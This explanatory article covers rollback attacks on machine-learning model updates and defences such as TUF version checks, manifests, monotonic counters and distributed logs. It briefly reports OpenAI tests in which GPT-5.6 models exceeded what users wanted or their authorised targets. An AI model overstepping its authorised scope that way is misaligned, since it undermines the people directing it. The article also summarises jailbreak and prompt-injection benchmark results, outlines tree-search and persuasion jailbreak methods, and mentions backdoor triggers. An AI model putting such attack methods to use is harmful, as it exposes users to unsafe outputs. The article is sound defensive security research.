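# Rollback attacks on machine-learning model updates, and how distributed audit logs counter them

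## What a model rollback attack is

A model rollback attack makes a device, server or user run an outdated version of a machine-learning model as if it were the current one. The publisher released, signed and once recommended the outdated version, and the attacker neither alters its files nor forges a signature. The attack works because an ordinary signature check tests for authenticity (the files come from the publisher, unaltered) but not freshness (the files are the newest version the publisher has authorised).

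Researchers first described the attack for ordinary software. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. They described a "replay attack", in which someone serves old, correctly signed packages with known security holes. The Update Framework, a project that grew out of that work and designs secure update systems, uses the name "rollback attack" on its *Security* page. Its specification treats the files it delivers as opaque, whether they hold a program or plain text, so the definition also applies unchanged to the weights of a neural network. How much harm an old model does has to be measured separately, on models.

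### How an update reaches its user

A model here is a set of files: the weights (the numbers that training produces), a configuration, and usually a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for openly published models. The publisher trains and saves a new version, then computes its digest, a short string that a hash function derives from the exact bytes. Changing one byte changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share a digest under a modern hash function. The publisher then signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that digest.

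The publisher also records the signature in an append-only log, to which the operator can add entries but where nobody can change or remove one undetected. The publisher then uploads the model and signature to a hub, a site such as Hugging Face where publishers share models. The user downloads both, recomputes the digest and verifies the signature. Hashing takes almost all the time. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to hash and sign the 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B, while verification added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

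Some models take a shorter route. *Wactorz* (2026), a system for running software agents on small machines near the sensors they read, keeps all models on one main machine. Each version name resolves to a digest, and a pointer marks the active version, which the agents serve. The operator of a hosted model loads the weights on its own servers and sends users only the answers.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their models, but fewer than 2% of the models on the hub are signed, according to figures that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Where nobody checks signatures, an attacker can supply a malicious file directly and doesn't need an old version. Where signing works, the attacker can still try a rollback. Cappos and colleagues found that package managers without signatures would install any package, while several that used signatures would still install an old one.

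### Five versions of one model

Suppose a publisher has released and signed versions 1 to 5 of a model. Version 3 has a known weakness, which version 4 repairs. For example, someone may have stolen version 3's weights. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) starts from that case. A thief who holds the weights can compute inputs that fool the model, so the owner replaces it with a new version. Bringing version 3 back would let the thief attack a model whose weights he already has.

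An attacker offers version 3 of a model to a device running version 5. M₃ denotes the files of version 3, d₃ = H(M₃) their digest, and σ₃ the publisher's signature on the statement "this model, version 3, digest d₃". The attacker needs a copy of all three, which anyone could have kept from the day of release, but doesn't need a key. The device then runs its checks.

1. It computes the digest of the files it has received and gets d₃.
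2. It compares this with the digest in the signed statement. They match, because these are the bytes that the publisher hashed.
3. It verifies σ₃ with the publisher's public key. The signature is valid, because the publisher did sign that statement.
4. If it also demands proof that the log contains the signature, the proof is valid too, because the publisher logged version 3 when it came out.

These four results are the same whether or not versions 4 and 5 exist, because releasing a new version does not invalidate the old signature. Short-lived certificates do not help either. In Sigstore, the signing service on which Meiklejohn and colleagues build, a certificate typically lasts about ten minutes, but that limits when the publisher can sign, not how long the signature stays valid. The version number in the statement cannot reveal a rollback by itself, because "version 3" is true and the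 device needs something to compare it with. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*, a plain-language companion to the 2008 study, explains that software has the same problem, since the client can tell that its distribution signed the list of packages but cannot tell that the list is old.

In 2008, most package managers refused to replace an installed package with an older one, so the attack that Cappos and colleagues describe worked only when a user installed a package for the first time. Definitions of a rollback attack differ on whether this case counts. The Update Framework's specification refers to software older than what "the client previously knew to be available", which excludes a new machine because it has no record of earlier versions. The broader definition includes the new machine, since it covers any authentic but outdated version passed off as current. It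 seems the better definition for models, because a new server or a rebuilt container may fetch its model from scratch each time it starts.

The usual way of loading models makes rollback attacks easier. RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection* lists common calls that fetch a model by a floating name, such as the branch "main" or the tag "v1.0.0". Such a call returns whatever files the name points to at that moment and contains no information about what it returned before. A user can instead pin the model to one exact revision. This prevents a rollback to version 3 but also blocks the update to version 6, so someone has to change the pin by hand whenever a fix comes out.

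### Where the attacker can stand

An attacker who takes over the publisher's account on a hub controls what the hub offers under the publisher's name. Such takeovers need not be difficult. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. The intruder can roll the model back without supplying a new one, by pointing "main" at the files of version 3. This deceives everyone who loads the model by that name, and the publisher too until someone there checks. Control of the account does not always include control of the signing key. But if the hub also vouches for the publisher's identity at the moment of signing, as the same paper suggests for convenience, the intruder can probably obtain new signatures as well. He could then release the bytes of version 3 again as "version 6". Comparing digests would reveal the reuse even though comparing version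 numbers would not, but the intruder could defeat the digest comparison by changing one byte.

The attack is easier for someone who controls the hub or a mirror that copies it, because the hub or mirror stores the old versions and tells users which one is newest. It holds no signing key, but the attack doesn't require one. Becoming a mirror was easy in 2008, when Cappos and colleagues applied to five Linux distributions with false credentials and obtained an official mirror on all five. A dishonest hub can also target one company, sending it version 3 while sending version 5 to everyone else, including the publisher if it checks. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was produced, counts hubs among its adversaries and gives the example of a hub that presents a model with a different model's signature. A careful user would notice that mismatch, but a rollback creates no mismatch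 because the old model comes with its own signature.

A network attacker controls the traffic but neither endpoint. *Sentry* (2025), which describes a system that authenticates models as they load into a graphics processor, distinguishes two parts of the route. Between hub and user, the attacker deceives the user by answering their request with version 3. Between publisher and hub, the attacker could replay an old upload in place of the new one, which would deceive the hub and, through it, everyone who later downloads the model. Encrypted connections make both attacks much harder for an outsider, but they don't protect against a dishonest hub, because the hub is itself one end of the connection.

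When a model is stored on a device, the attacker may well be the device's owner. In *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls the operating system or has physical access to the device. Their setting is the car, where a driver might want to bypass a paywall or a software speed limit. If version 5 of a driving model enforces a limit that version 3 did not, the driver has a motive to copy version 3 back from an old disk image. Doing so deceives the manufacturer, or anyone else who relies on the car running what it is supposed to run.

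A trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates running code even from the operating system, does not remove this problem, because it protects memory while the saved state sits on an ordinary disk. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2025) describes an attacker who controls that disk and feeds the protected program authentic but outdated data. The attacker's target may also be something other than the model. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, saves the trained model together with a privacy budget, which caps how much the system may reveal about individuals. Restoring an earlier saved state would restore budget that the system had already used, so *MammothDP* includes rollback protection.

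The operator of a hosted model can carry out a rollback attack more easily than anyone else. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the provider controls the entire serving system, and the client sees only text and a little metadata. An operator who advertises version 5 but serves version 3 deceives every client at once. Clients can't run the checks in the numbered list because they have no files to hash. An operator can also be the victim of a rollback attack. In the design of *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, each serving copy of a model looks for a newer version after every request, and software then decides whether to switch. Someone who tampered with the list of versions could keep some copies on an old version while the operator believed that all of them had been updated.

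### What the attack is not

Tampering with version 5 changes its bytes, and therefore its digest. The publisher never signed the new digest, so step 2 or 3 above rejects the modified version.

A freeze attack keeps a system on its current version. Uptane's *Threat Model*, written for the computers inside vehicles, describes it as repeatedly sending the last known update after a newer one has come out. If the device in the example were still on version 3, an attacker could freeze it there by hiding versions 4 and 5. The device would end up running the same weak model as in a rollback, but a rule against going backwards would not stop the attack, because the device would never be offered an older version than the one it had.

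A mix-and-match attack, as The Update Framework calls it, gives the client files that never belonged together. Models are vulnerable to it when their parts are downloaded separately. The calls that RedDotRocket lists fetch the weights and the tokenizer individually, each with its own revision, so an attacker could pair the weights of version 5 with the tokenizer of version 3. Meiklejohn and colleagues' library supports a single signature over the whole directory, which prevents this attack on the files inside it.

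Rollback is one kind of model substitution, which means serving any model other than the one stated. The substitute may be a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the right one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also describes a provider that serves the plain base model to a client who has paid for a fine-tuned one. Defences against substitution do not always work against rollback. *AttestLLM* (2025) embeds device-specific watermarks in a model's weights, and when all the parameters were replaced in a test, every layer failed the check. An older version that the publisher had watermarked for the same device might pass, unless the publisher changed the watermarks between releases.

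An authorised rollback is the hardest kind to distinguish from an attack, because technically it is the same event. For example, an administrator may restore version 4 to recover a service after version 5 crashes. Burke and colleagues object that earlier protections treated every such return as an attack and left administrators no sanctioned way to make one. In their system, REBOUND, an administrator declares the rollback, and a trusted component that every change must pass through checks it against policy and records it in a tamper-evident log. The decision and the record distinguish an authorised rollback from an attack, but both can go wrong. A compromised administrator may use valid authority to order a return to version 3, though the log still records who gave the order. Burke and colleagues also describe a subtler attack, in which someone who controls storage gives an honest administrator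 an old list of permitted versions whose seal is still valid. If the publisher has since removed version 3 from the list, the administrator cannot see that and may choose it in good faith.

### Blocking and exposing

The first of two sorts of defence is a version check, which aims to block the attack. Wilde and colleagues state that once a device has installed version v, it must reject every v′ < v. The device in the example would reject version 3 before running it, if it had kept a reliable record of reaching version 5. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, place such checks in a separate layer, between verifying the signature and deciding whether to trust the content. They write about signed bundles of documents for offline assistants, but the layering also applies to model weights, because version 5 may be the newest and still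 be a bad model.

A log is meant to expose the attack. Meiklejohn and colleagues take the idea from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It lets a site's owner find a false certificate after it has been issued, but doesn't stop anyone from issuing one. The researchers argue that a log for models assures users that they are seeing the same files at a given version as everyone else. This assurance doesn't help a device that receives version 3 when it should have received version 5, because its copy matches everyone else's version 3.

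Their proposal also has publishers watch the log for signatures they did not intend. A rollback produces no new signature, so a publisher would see nothing unusual while the device ran version 3. To expose the attack, somebody has to compare the version in use with the newest log entry, or the log has to record installations as well as releases, as REBOUND's does.

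## Measurements of how older model versions differ from newer ones

Version checks and logs are worth using only if an older model gives an attacker something the current one doesn't. Recent tests mostly suggest that it does, because newer language models usually resist attacks better than the ones they replace. There are exceptions, such as a 2026 comparison in which attacks succeeded three times as often on a new release as on its predecessor.

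### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods with 60 harmful questions on four Llama models and eight GPT models. It counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original question. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Small models sometimes did better than large ones, but only because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and produced nonsense. A very old model may fail in the same way, in which case an attacker would gain little by restoring it.

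*SoK* (2026), a survey that tested models released from 2023 to 2025, describes a "qualitative leap" in the resistance of recent reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the strongest attacks, some of them spread over several turns of conversation, still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI has since reported that, by its own assessment, GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also checks Astra against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. If Astra now blocks a jailbreak that once worked on Sol, a rollback to Sol would let attackers use it again.

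Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, give more exact figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relays results from a benchmark that gave the attacker up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. On the same benchmark, the rates were 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so rolling Sol back to GPT-5.5 would have raised the attacker's success rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

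A rollback may also leave other defences in place. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that injections against Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. If those safeguards run separately from the model, an attacker who restores only the old weights still has to get past them, but a device that runs the weights alone lacks that protection.

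A difference between two versions means little unless the tests match. For Opus 4.6 alone, VentureBeat gives injection rates from 0% after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment to 78.6% after 200 attempts on a graphical interface without safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition of the benchmark. It warns against reading this as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed. When *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt, the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A comparison based on one answer per prompt could therefore easily show a security improvement that is only due to chance.

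### What an attacker gains from the old weights

The attackers in these tests could only send inputs and read outputs. A thief who has copied version 3's weights, as in the five-version example, can do much more. To fool an image classifier, he runs a picture through his copy and works backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects the score of the label he wants. He then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this score, and repeats. The result is an adversarial example, x̃, which looks like the original picture x but receives the wrong label:

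M(x̃) = t ≠ M(x), with d(x, x̃) < ε

Here M is the model, t is the label the attacker wants, d measures the distance between the two pictures, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They explain that working backwards through known weights is the most efficient way to find adversarial inputs. An attacker without the weights has to estimate the same information from many queries. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with complete knowledge of the system, and suggest that systems stop responding after several bad inputs. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can make most of their failed attempts in private, but can't test against parts of the system they don't have.

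Once the owner replaces the stolen model, attacks the thief built on it work only if they transfer to the new one. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* measured how often this happens on three image tasks. For each task, the researchers trained 50 versions with the same architecture and original data, but added different synthetic images to each so that the versions would have different weaknesses. They then chose a sequence of eight, picking each new version for its resistance to attacks built on all the earlier ones.

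The researchers next made 1,000 images that fooled one version and tried them on another. On average, 19% of the everyday-object images also fooled the other version, compared with 13% for skin lesions and 2% for faces. Attacks built with several stolen versions succeeded far more often. Images built with all seven earlier versions of the object classifier fooled version 8 in 75.2% of attempts. An input filter that recognises attacks built on earlier versions cut this to 22.5%.

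These figures all assume that the owner has retired the stolen version. If the thief can bring it back, his attack images no longer need to work on a different version. The researchers kept only images that had already fooled the source model, so the success rate on that model is 100%. For the object classifier, a rollback to a single stolen version would raise the thief's success rate from an average of 19% to 100%. If the owner ships a filter with each version, the rollback might also restore an old filter made before anyone knew of the theft. The rollback would be hard to detect from accuracy on ordinary inputs, since the 50 object classifiers averaged 91.4% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

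The thief gains less by rolling back an ordinary update. The 2024 researchers built their versions to differ, and they found that models which differ only in their random starting point or the order of their training data share many more weaknesses. Consistent with this, the later paper *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between language models to similarities in how they represent their inputs. A successor trained from the same base as its predecessor probably keeps many of its weaknesses. The thief can exploit those directly in the new version, so rollback is most useful when the update fixed them.

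The same reasoning applies to a known backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model during training. The trigger's effect is stored in the weights, so an exact copy of version 3 still responds to it, however thoroughly the publisher removed it from version 4. If the removal was incomplete, the trigger may still work in version 4, without a rollback.

### Updates that lose robustness

An update can also create weaknesses. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) examined seven published image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They ranked the models by robustness and treated each switch from a weaker to a stronger one as an update, although the models were not successive releases of one product. For each of 2,000 test images, they searched separately for an adversarial example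 against the old model and against the new one.

In every such update, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images had withstood attack on the old model but failed on the new one. In the worst case, 6.3% of the images lost their protection and 7.2% gained it, so the share that an attacker could get misclassified fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%. For an attacker who cares about one particular image, such as his own face, the update could make the attack possible or block it.

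A publisher who measures only accuracy may miss a much larger loss of robustness to attack. Angioni and colleagues tested an existing method that trains a new model to keep its predecessor's correct answers. In one update, it cut the error rate on ordinary images from 15.48% to 5.35% but raised the error rate under attack from 44.05% to 84.05%. Their own method, which also trains on adversarial examples, avoided that increase but barely reduced smaller losses. Over the ten worst updates, the average share of images that lost protection fell from about 4.9% to 4.7%.

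Two years later, a much larger test found losses in commercial language models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods on all three models. In tree search, an attacking model tries several wordings, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them based on the target's replies. In persuasion, it rewrites the request only once, for instance by appealing to authority. Franco counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

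| Successful attacks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, child-safety requests | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |

The most relevant comparison for rollback is between Fable 5 and its direct successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was safer overall, regardless of how many judges Franco required to agree. Part of its lead under tree search arose because it returned an answer to only 56.1% of the prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Missing answers don't explain the difference under persuasion, which remains when only the prompts that each model answered are counted. However, Fable 5.1 improved on child-safety requests,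 where Fable 5 was weak. Tree search got harmful answers to these requests from Fable 5.1 about half as often as from Fable 5.

Franco acknowledges one serious flaw in his comparison. He attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a different attacking model, so a better attacker might account for some of the increase. He argues that a better attacker should help both methods about equally, and says the gap between the two Fable models under tree search was exactly zero among answered prompts, although his own results give 9.74% and 12.07%. The contrast with persuasion, where success rose about fourteenfold, is still large. But persuasion allows only one try, so the attacker's writing skill may well matter more there. Franco defends the direction of the change, not its size, and he has not rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

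Developers' own reports contain similar reversals. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and to prefilling, in which someone writes the beginning of the model's answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. In a later OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, exceeded its authorised targets in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. The two OpenAI tests involve no attacker, but they too suggest that a middle version can behave worse than the versions before and after it.

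### What this means for preferring the newest version

A newer version can therefore be less secure than an older one, and which version is more secure depends on the attack. A rule that always prefers the newest version is still useful, even when that version is weaker on average, because it stops the attacker from choosing the version.

Let s(v, a) be the success rate of attack a against version v, and let n be the newest version. If the device runs only n, the attacker's highest success rate is the maximum of s(n, a) over the attacks available to him. If he can also choose the version, it is the maximum of s(v, a) over all versions and available attacks. This second maximum is never smaller, because he can leave the newest version in place when no older version is easier to attack.

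Franco's results show how much an attacker could gain by choosing the model version, although he tested hosted models, for which the operator makes that choice. Attempts to get help with financial and other crimes by persuasion succeeded 15.7% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 0.5% on Fable 5, so an attacker using this method would keep Fable 5.1. An attacker using tree search to get harmful answers to child-safety requests would restore Fable 5 instead.

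A rule against returning to older versions hurts an honest operator who discovers that version 5 works worse for him than version 4. The publisher can help by signing the weights of version 4 again as version 6, which satisfies a rule that checks only version numbers. Otherwise the rule needs an exception for authorised rollbacks. Some operators also can't drop an old version at once. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that had to keep old models running beside new ones until enough data from the new model had accumulated, so known weaknesses stayed exploitable for long periods.

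It therefore seems better for a device to run the newest version its publisher still authorises, and for the publisher to base that authorisation on tests. Franco recommends testing every release separately for each category of harm, because results for one version don't carry over to the next. A publisher who waited for a release that was better against every attack might never ship one, since even the best updates Angioni and colleagues tested left about 2% of images newly exposed.

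## How a device can tell that a model is out of date

A valid signature doesn't show whether a newer model exists, so a device needs other evidence. Without a public log, it can compare the offered version with the highest version it has stored, and it can refuse any signed statement that has expired. The Update Framework (TUF) uses both checks.

### Four signing roles and the order of checks

TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The targets role signs a list of the available files, with the length and digest of each. A large publisher may have several lists from different teams, so the snapshot role signs a file with the current version number of every list. The timestamp role frequently signs a new short statement of the snapshot's version and digest, even when nothing has changed. The root role signs the list of keys that belong to each role.

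The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because an automated process uses it, but the other keys should stay offline. The publisher can require signatures from several keys for one role, so that a thief needs more than one. Every signed file has its own version number and expiry date. On each update, the device works through the files in a fixed order.

1. Root: the device starts from a root file that came with its software and fetches later ones one at a time. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys must have signed each one, so a device that missed several key changes can still follow them. The latest root file must not have expired.
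2. Timestamp: after verifying the signature, the device compares the version number with the one it stored last time. If the new number is lower, it reports a rollback attack. If the numbers are equal, nothing has changed and it stops. The snapshot number inside must not have fallen either, and the timestamp must not have expired.
3. Snapshot: this file must match the timestamp and have a valid signature. None of the lists it names may have a lower version number than before, and none may have disappeared. The device then checks the expiry date.
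4. Targets list: its signature must be valid, its version must match the snapshot, and it must not have expired.
5. Model files: their digests must match the targets list.

The device stores each signed file that passes and uses the stored numbers for its next comparison. Because it downloads the model last, it can detect most rollbacks from a few small files, before fetching hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

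### The five versions under these checks

Suppose the publisher in the five-version example released version 3 on day 60, version 4 on day 90 and version 5 on day 120. Its server signs a new timestamp every day, numbered by the day and valid for seven days. The snapshot and targets list have the same number as the model. It is now day 130. The device last updated yesterday, so it has stored timestamp 129 and snapshot 5.

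An attacker who kept everything from day 80 can offer timestamp 80, snapshot 3, list 3 and the files M₃, all with valid signatures. The device stops at the timestamp, because 80 is lower than 129, and reports a rollback attack. If the attacker instead passes on today's timestamp with the old snapshot, the snapshot doesn't match the version in the timestamp. If he passes on all the current signed files and swaps only the model, its digest d₃ doesn't match the d₅ on the current list. The publisher's old signature on version 3 doesn't help him, because TUF takes the digest from the newest list.

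A device can still install an old model if the publisher leaves it on the current list. One list can contain many files, and TUF leaves the application to choose among them. If list 5 still includes version 3 under its own name, perhaps for customers who depend on it, a program that asks for version 3 will get it and every check will pass.

TUF's version numbers apply to the lists, not the models, so an authorised rollback needs no exception to the rules. To return everyone to version 4 of the model, the publisher issues list 6 with the digest of the version 4 files.

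Expiry dates limit a freeze attack. If an attacker starts withholding new files from a device on day 90, the newest timestamp that still leads to version 3 is from day 89 and expires on day 96. After that, the device should report a possible freeze. However, in the order of checks published in The Update Framework's specification, the device stops without an error if the timestamp number is unchanged, before it checks the expiry date. An attacker could therefore keep sending timestamp 89 to avoid the expiry check. The specification also has a general rule against trusting expired files, so the device should check the expiry date of its stored timestamp as well.

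### New devices, wrong clocks and stolen keys

A new device has no stored numbers, so it skips the comparisons and depends on expiry dates. On day 130 it would still refuse the files from day 80, because that timestamp expired on day 87. But a new device is vulnerable just after a release. Until day 126, an attacker could send it the timestamp from day 119 and have it install version 4 instead of version 5. The publisher can shorten this period by making timestamps expire sooner. TUF doesn't secure the first installation, so the device must get its initial root file through another trustworthy route.

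The new device loses this protection too if its clock is wrong. If the clock shows day 85, the device will accept the timestamp from day 80 and install version 3. An established device with the same faulty clock would still refuse the timestamp, because it has stored the number 129. TUF's specification lists clocks as an open question and says that many users seem to have incorrect ones.

An attacker can return an established device to the state of a new one by erasing its stored files, or can restore an old disk image that contains version 3 and its matching timestamp. A device with a correct clock would detect this restoration at the next update, but TUF's checks run during updates, not each time a model loads. The car owner from the earlier example could avoid the checks by keeping the car offline.

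Stolen keys cause more serious trouble, depending on which ones the thief has. Working through the checks for an attacker who also controls the device's connection gives these results:

| Keys stolen | Device already on version 5 | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Freeze until snapshot 5 expires | Version 3, if snapshot 3 and list 3 have not expired |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Freeze until list 5 expires | Version 3, if list 3 has not expired |
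| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Any files the attacker chooses | Any files the attacker chooses |
| Enough root keys | Any files, and control of all later keys | Any files, and control of all later keys |

The Update Framework describes the risk from a stolen timestamp key as minimal. That seems right for established devices, but the risk to new ones depends on how long the publisher lets old snapshots stay valid. If an attacker steals enough root keys, the specification advises assuming that they have taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

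An attacker who steals the timestamp key can also use the version check to block the publisher's updates. In this fast-forward attack, the attacker signs a timestamp numbered one million, and the device then rejects the publisher's genuine timestamp 131 as a rollback. To recover, the publisher replaces the stolen key through the root role, and devices then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot. This erases their record of earlier versions, but an attacker still can't replay the old chain, because devices no longer accept files signed with the retired key.

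### The IETF sequence number

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a simpler check for small connected devices. Each update comes with a manifest, a signed description that includes the digest of the files. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, requires each manifest to have a sequence number that only increases from one manifest to the next. A device must reject any manifest with a lower number than one it already has. Publishers can use the signing time as the number so that separate teams don't have to coordinate, but the device must not treat it as a date.

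This rule stops version 3 from replacing version 5. It doesn't help a device that has been offline since version 2, because version 3 has a higher number than the model the device is running. The attacker can move the device forward to a version with a known weakness. TUF would prevent this because the old timestamp would have expired. The IETF model makes expiry dates optional and recommends them where the device has a secure source of time.

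For the offline device, Moran and colleagues suggest remedies that depend on the attacker. If the attacker is on the network, the device can show its user the update's expiry date and ask for confirmation, since people usually know today's date. If the attacker is the user, as the car owner might be, the device needs an online check, for example with a trusted time server. The last update for a discontinued product should have no expiry date, because nothing will replace it.

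A device also needs a rule for when the newest version won't run. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) set out a draft format for these manifests in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*. It requires a device to check for rollback before carrying out any of a manifest's instructions, including those for starting the software. The device must choose the latest valid manifest. If that one fails, the application's policy may allow the device to try the next latest.

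Permitted reasons for falling back include a crash, missing files and a failed integrity check. This can keep a device working after a bad update, but it also gives an attacker another way to bring back an old model. If the attacker can damage version 5's files or make it crash, the device may return to version 4 by itself, provided it still has a copy. The draft says that falling back doesn't suit every application, and that trusted execution environments may require the device to stop instead.

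### The go-tuf flaw

A version check can't detect a rollback if the software doesn't read the version number it stored. This happened in go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF. According to the original advisory, GitHub's *GHSA 66x3 6cw3 v5gj*, the client ignored previously trusted files when it updated any role other than root. It compared each new version number with the default value of zero, so the check always passed.

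In the example, go-tuf would have compared timestamp 80 with 0 instead of 129. The expiry check might still have caught the attack. NIST's record of the vulnerability, *CVE-2022-29173 Detail* (May 2022), mentions no fault in that check, so the attacker would probably have needed old files that hadn't yet expired. A publisher whose timestamps expired after a week would have been much less exposed than one whose timestamps lasted a year.

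The client also saved timestamp and snapshot files as trusted before confirming that the files they referred to had the right versions. Version 0.3.0 fixed both problems, and NIST lists no remedy other than upgrading. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the flaw because update mechanisms based on TUF are common in software supply chains.

A developer could easily miss a mistake like this. An honest server gives every update a higher number than the last, so a client that compares the new number with zero behaves exactly like one that compares it with the stored number. To find the flaw, someone has to give the client a newer file and then offer it an older one.

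### Protecting the stored version

Even correct software fails if an attacker can change the number it reads. A trusted execution environment can seal its data, which means encrypting them with a device-specific key before writing them to disk. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that after a restart, the environment can confirm that it wrote the data but not that they are the latest version. An attacker can therefore roll back the sealed record of the newest model as well as the model itself. The environment can't keep the record in its protected memory instead, because that memory loses its contents when the program stops.

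A monotonic counter solves this by keeping a number in protected hardware that survives a loss of power and can rise but never fall. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, describe how a program uses one. Whenever it saves its state, it first raises the counter C by one and then seals the new value, c, together with the state. On restarting, it accepts the saved state only if

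c = C.

If the device saved its state once for each of the five releases, C is 5. The sealed file from version 3 contains c = 3, and the attacker can't change this without the sealing key, so the device rejects the file.

A badly timed crash can produce the same mismatch. Suppose the device raises C to 6 for the next release and loses power before it saves the new state. When it restarts, it finds c = 5 and C = 6, exactly as if an attacker had put back the previous file. It can refuse to start, although nobody has attacked it, or it can accept a file that is one step old, which would also let an attacker put back the previous file. If the device instead saves the state before raising the counter, a crash may leave it with c = 6 and C = 5. If it accepts that, an attacker could interrupt it several times, collect different states that all have the number 6, and choose which one to use.

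Memoir, which Parno, Lorch and colleagues presented in 2011, keeps a hash of a program's entire history of requests in protected hardware. After a crash, the program loads its last saved state and repeats the request that the crash interrupted. If adding that request to the saved history produces the hash in the hardware, the saved state was only one request behind and the program can carry on. This works only when repeating a request always gives the same result. Brandenburger and colleagues give this restriction as a reason for avoiding such schemes. Installing a particular model version would usually meet the condition, but a training step that draws new random samples would not.

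Hardware counters are also slow and tied to one machine. Manufacturers make each increase take several milliseconds so that nobody can run the counter up to its maximum. This delay hardly matters for a model that changes once a month, but it matters much more for a service that must save its state after every request, such as one that tracks a privacy budget. In a data centre, an operator may stop a program on one server and restart it on another. The new server has a different counter, so moving the program safely requires help from a trusted party.

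A device that only needs to store its lowest acceptable model version has an easier task. It can store that number in the counter itself, install version 5, confirm that the model works, and then raise the counter to 5. If it crashes just before raising the counter, it will still accept version 4 for a while, but it won't treat the crash as an attack. The publisher would have to reserve a counter for each model and accept that a mistaken increase is permanent.

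### Spreading the record over several machines

Several machines can also store the latest number for one another, so an attacker has to make enough of them lose it to succeed. ROTE, a system that Matetic and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with a group of servers that have trusted execution environments. When a program saves its state, it sends the new counter value to the other servers, which keep it in protected memory. After a restart, the program requests the latest value from them, so it doesn't need the slow hardware counter.

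Let f be the number of servers whose protection an attacker may have broken, and u the number that may be unreachable or restarting. ROTE needs n = f + 2u + 1 servers, and each operation must get answers from f + u + 1 of them. Any two sets of that size share at least f + 1 servers, so at least one uncompromised server that stored the latest value will also answer the next request. With f = 1 and u = 1, the group has four servers and needs three answers. Its designers assume that the operator sets up the group honestly and that the servers don't all restart together, which would erase the values held in memory.

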